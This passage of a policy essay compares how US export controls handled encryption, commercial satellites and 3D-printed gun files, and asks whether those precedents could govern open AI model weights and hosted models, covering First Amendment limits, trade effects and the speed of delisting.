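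Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even if nobody can read the game's object code. This argument is weaker when users can use the same model through a website. A developer might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason for the restriction that was unrelated to the message.

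The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, disagrees, arguing that code is still speech and that people need access to tools such as language models to exercise their freedom of expression. *Junger* gives this some support, because the judges found that a program can be protected speech even though it performs a function. Researchers who study how a model works internally also need its weights, and they publish modified weights with their papers so that others can check the results. But the EFF's argument about access to tools would also protect many things besides weights, including the chips that run them.

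Rozenshtein has the better argument when a company posts weights so that customers can run its model. The case for protection looks stronger when a researcher posts a small modified model to demonstrate a finding, because those weights are part of a scientific exchange. A rule with a high computing threshold would not apply to most such researchers.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing regime for weights should have First Amendment protections anyway. Going by *Bernstein*, these would include specific grounds for refusal, a deadline that also binds the President, and prompt court review. Commerce's current system would fail on much the same points as in 1999, because the final appeal to the President has no deadline and ECRA bars most court review.

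Including those protections would be sensible. If Congress left them out and a court later decided that weights were speech, it could strike down the whole licensing system, perhaps just when the government needed it. The main objection is that judges would have to assess classified evidence about a model's dangers in a few weeks, and if they wrongly allowed publication, nobody could take the weights back. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping a restriction in force during a short appeal.

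Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they describe restrictions on open releases as an administrative prior restraint. These positions can be consistent if a rule that delays a model's release also delays the code and documentation that come with it.

### Commercial satellites

Satellites moved in both directions between the two lists. Communications satellites started on the Munitions List, and the Bush and Clinton administrations transferred them to Commerce in stages between 1992 and 1996. American companies wanted to launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral crashed seconds after liftoff. Loral engineers helped investigate, and a congressional committee later concluded that they and engineers from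 another company, Hughes, had given China information that could improve its rockets and missiles. Loral eventually paid a $20 million penalty, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

Congress responded in October 1998 with a law that put all commercial satellites and their parts on the Munitions List from March 15, 1999. The law also covered satellites going to close allies, so a British operator that wanted an American satellite had to wait for State's approval, and American engineers needed approval for many technical discussions with the operator.

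American manufacturers then lost market share. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put their share of the world commercial satellite market at 73 percent in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. A 2006 analysis in *The Space Review* gave a smaller drop, from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent afterward. Customers ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a single contract could shift the share by five percentage points.

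The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space offered "ITAR-free" satellites, designed without parts from the Munitions List so that customers could launch them from China. Chinese rockets launched about half a dozen between 2005 and 2012. The label was hard to guarantee. In 2013 the American chip supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle State Department charges that included misclassifying chips for use in space, and Thales dropped its ITAR-free line around the same time.

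There is dispute over how much of the lost market share the ITAR caused. The trade group's comparison begins four years before the law took effect, so other causes could explain part of the fall. The telecommunications crash of 2001 cut orders, European manufacturers had become better competitors, and Boeing had technical problems with one of its main satellite models. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, companies blamed the ITAR for roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012, but these were their own estimates, and the companies wanted the rules changed.

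The ITAR probably hurt US satellite makers, since foreign buyers said they wanted to avoid it and a competitor built a product for them. But the figures can't show that it caused most of the decline. Events after satellites returned to Commerce's control can't show this either, because orders for large satellites soon collapsed and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for itself.

Congress had to pass a second law before satellites could return to the Commerce Department's list. The Defense and State Departments reported in 2012 that most communications satellites could safely come off the Munitions List. Congress gave the President authority to move them in January 2013, and most moved on November 10, 2014. The change made it easier for American companies to sell satellites to allies. Congress kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there, so the companies did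 not regain the Chinese launches that had started the dispute.

AI developers could lose foreign customers much faster than satellite makers did. An operator keeps a satellite for 15 years, but a software company can often switch to another AI model in an afternoon. Chip makers might at first face long delays more than lost sales under an ITAR listing, because few companies can make a competitive AI chip and buyers have fewer alternatives.

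### Gun files

The gun-file dispute began in 2013, when a nonprofit called Defense Distributed posted design files for 3D-printable guns. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the State Department told the nonprofit to take the files down and later found that the ITAR covered some of them. By then people had downloaded the best-known design about 100,000 times.

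Defense Distributed sued, and the State Department defended its position for several years before settling in 2018. According to the later ruling in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, the department agreed to take certain files off the Munitions List and to let people distribute them even before the new rule was ready. A group of states sued and blocked the immediate release.

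Meanwhile, State and Commerce were planning to move most nonautomatic and semiautomatic guns to Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) that these guns gave the United States no critical military or intelligence advantage and had no inherently military function. Pistols could move because many civilians carry them, even though soldiers do too. Squad automatic weapons stayed on the Munitions List because they have few uses outside the military. A general-purpose AI model is closer to the pistol on this test, unless its hacking abilities are exceptional.

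After the move, Commerce still required authorization to export the guns to every country, and it expected about 6,000 more license applications. But a simple transfer of the gun files would have let anyone post them online without approval, because the EAR excludes published information. The ITAR had required approval for such posting.

BIS at first proposed to leave the publication rule alone. It received nearly 3,000 comments on its proposal, many of them about printed guns, and then added an exception. Today it is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, and it keeps a file subject to the EAR if all of the following are true:

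- Someone makes it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is for producing a complete gun or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism.
- It is in an electronic format that is ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

BIS reads "ready" fairly broadly. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) says the exception includes a design file that software can convert into machine instructions with little or no help from the user. Publishing a book about gunmaking or mailing a file to another American doesn't require a license.

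BIS argued that the exception respects the First Amendment because these files cause a machine to make a gun, and because people remain free to discuss the ideas. The government had made a similar argument about encryption. The argument is more convincing for gun files, since almost nobody reads machine instructions for pleasure or study, but some design files also explain how a gun works.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on January 23, 2020, the day the rules came out. In March, a judge let the guns move to the EAR but kept the files under the ITAR. The Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) reversed that order, holding that courts can't review a decision to remove an item from the Munitions List, just as they can't review a decision to add one. The files moved to the EAR on May 26, 2021.

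*The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, by the gun control group Everytown, called the exception inadequate and repeated the states' warning that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files. The exception does leave out many individual parts. It is hard to judge whether it has kept complete designs from spreading, because copies of the 2013 files were already on foreign websites. Foreign designers also publish their own gun designs. In 2020 a group with a leading member in Germany released the FGC-9, a mostly printed carbine that rebels in Myanmar have since used.

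### Whether the gun-file exception could reach open weights

BIS could add a paragraph to § 734.7 saying that model weights above some computing or capability threshold remain subject to the EAR if someone posts them online in a form that a computer can load and run. It could do this without first inviting public comments.

Weights, like gun files, are electronic files that people mostly feed to machines. A rule for weights like the one for gun files would still let a developer publish papers and code about the model. The old exemption for printed encryption code would not help anyone evade it, because printing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 70 million pages at 1,000 numbers to a page.

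The exception would also let BIS send is-informed letters about published weights, which it can't do now. Under a rule like the one for guns, an American website that hosted a dangerous model could need a license to keep offering it, even if thousands of people already had copies.

But a gun file is for making a gun, while the same model weights can be used to write a hospital's discharge notes or to help someone attack its computers. BIS would have to define dangerous models by their capabilities and explain why the restriction should also cover harmless uses. A threshold based on training computation would be easier to apply, but it would restrict some safe models and miss small ones trained for hacking.

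Applying the gun-file rule to model weights could also come close to banning their public release. BIS treats posting a covered gun file as a release to every destination in the world, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). For model weights, those destinations would include Iran and North Korea, so BIS would have trouble approving any public release. A developer could instead share the weights with approved users, but the model would no longer be open.

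If a court treated model weights as speech, the government would also have to show under *Junger* that the rule reduced a real harm. That would be difficult if a Chinese lab had published an equally capable model, and easier if an American model were clearly ahead, which is also when delaying its release would improve security most.

BIS could take a milder approach, modeled on its encryption rules. The same section of the EAR excludes some published encryption programs only if their source code meets separate conditions, which since 2000 have at times included notifying the government. BIS could require developers of the most capable open models to give it the weights a month before publication, without having to approve the release. Officials could test each model and warn hospitals or software companies about weaknesses it might exploit. A notice rule would be much easier to defend in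 court than a licensing rule, though it would not by itself stop a dangerous release.

### Markets, allies and how quickly a listing can end

Foreign competitors gained from strict controls on encryption and probably on satellites. US AI developers already face strong competition, even though most of their models are under no such controls. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Developers on OpenRouter may care more about price than most customers do, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. It still shows that customers have alternatives to US models.

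The satellite case shows most clearly how an ITAR listing can harm trade with allies. Congress was worried about China, but the 1998 law also made European customers wait for licenses and gave a European manufacturer a reason to design satellites without American parts. An ITAR listing for AI models would affect German and Japanese customers in the same way unless State wrote broad exemptions for them. Commerce can instead require licenses only for selected countries, as it did in the November 2026 chip rule.

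All three precedents involve things a buyer can take away. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that with a hosted model, only access crosses the border. Mistakenly approving a hosted model therefore does less lasting harm than mistakenly approving a gun file. A mistaken restriction on a hosted model takes effect immediately, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

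The three items took very different lengths of time to leave the Munitions List, depending largely on who had to act:

| Item | What it took to leave the Munitions List | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | An executive order, then Commerce rules | Weeks, though major loosening took three more years |
| Satellites | A new act of Congress, then agency rules | More than 15 years after the 1999 listing |
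| Gun files | Agency rules, delayed by a court | Three years after the 2018 proposal |

Commerce can tighten or loosen its own rules faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its firearms licensing rules in April 2024. Most of the changes took effect a month later, and the bureau amended the rules again after public comments. Its restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. This flexibility is useful for a technology that changes every few months, but it also makes the rules less predictable for companies and easier for an administration to give up in negotiations.

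If State listed frontier models by regulation, a later administration could remove them by regulation after notifying Congress. If Congress listed them by statute, as it did with satellites, they could stay on the list long after much stronger models were free to download. Lawmakers could limit that risk by having the listing expire after a year or two unless Congress voted to renew it.
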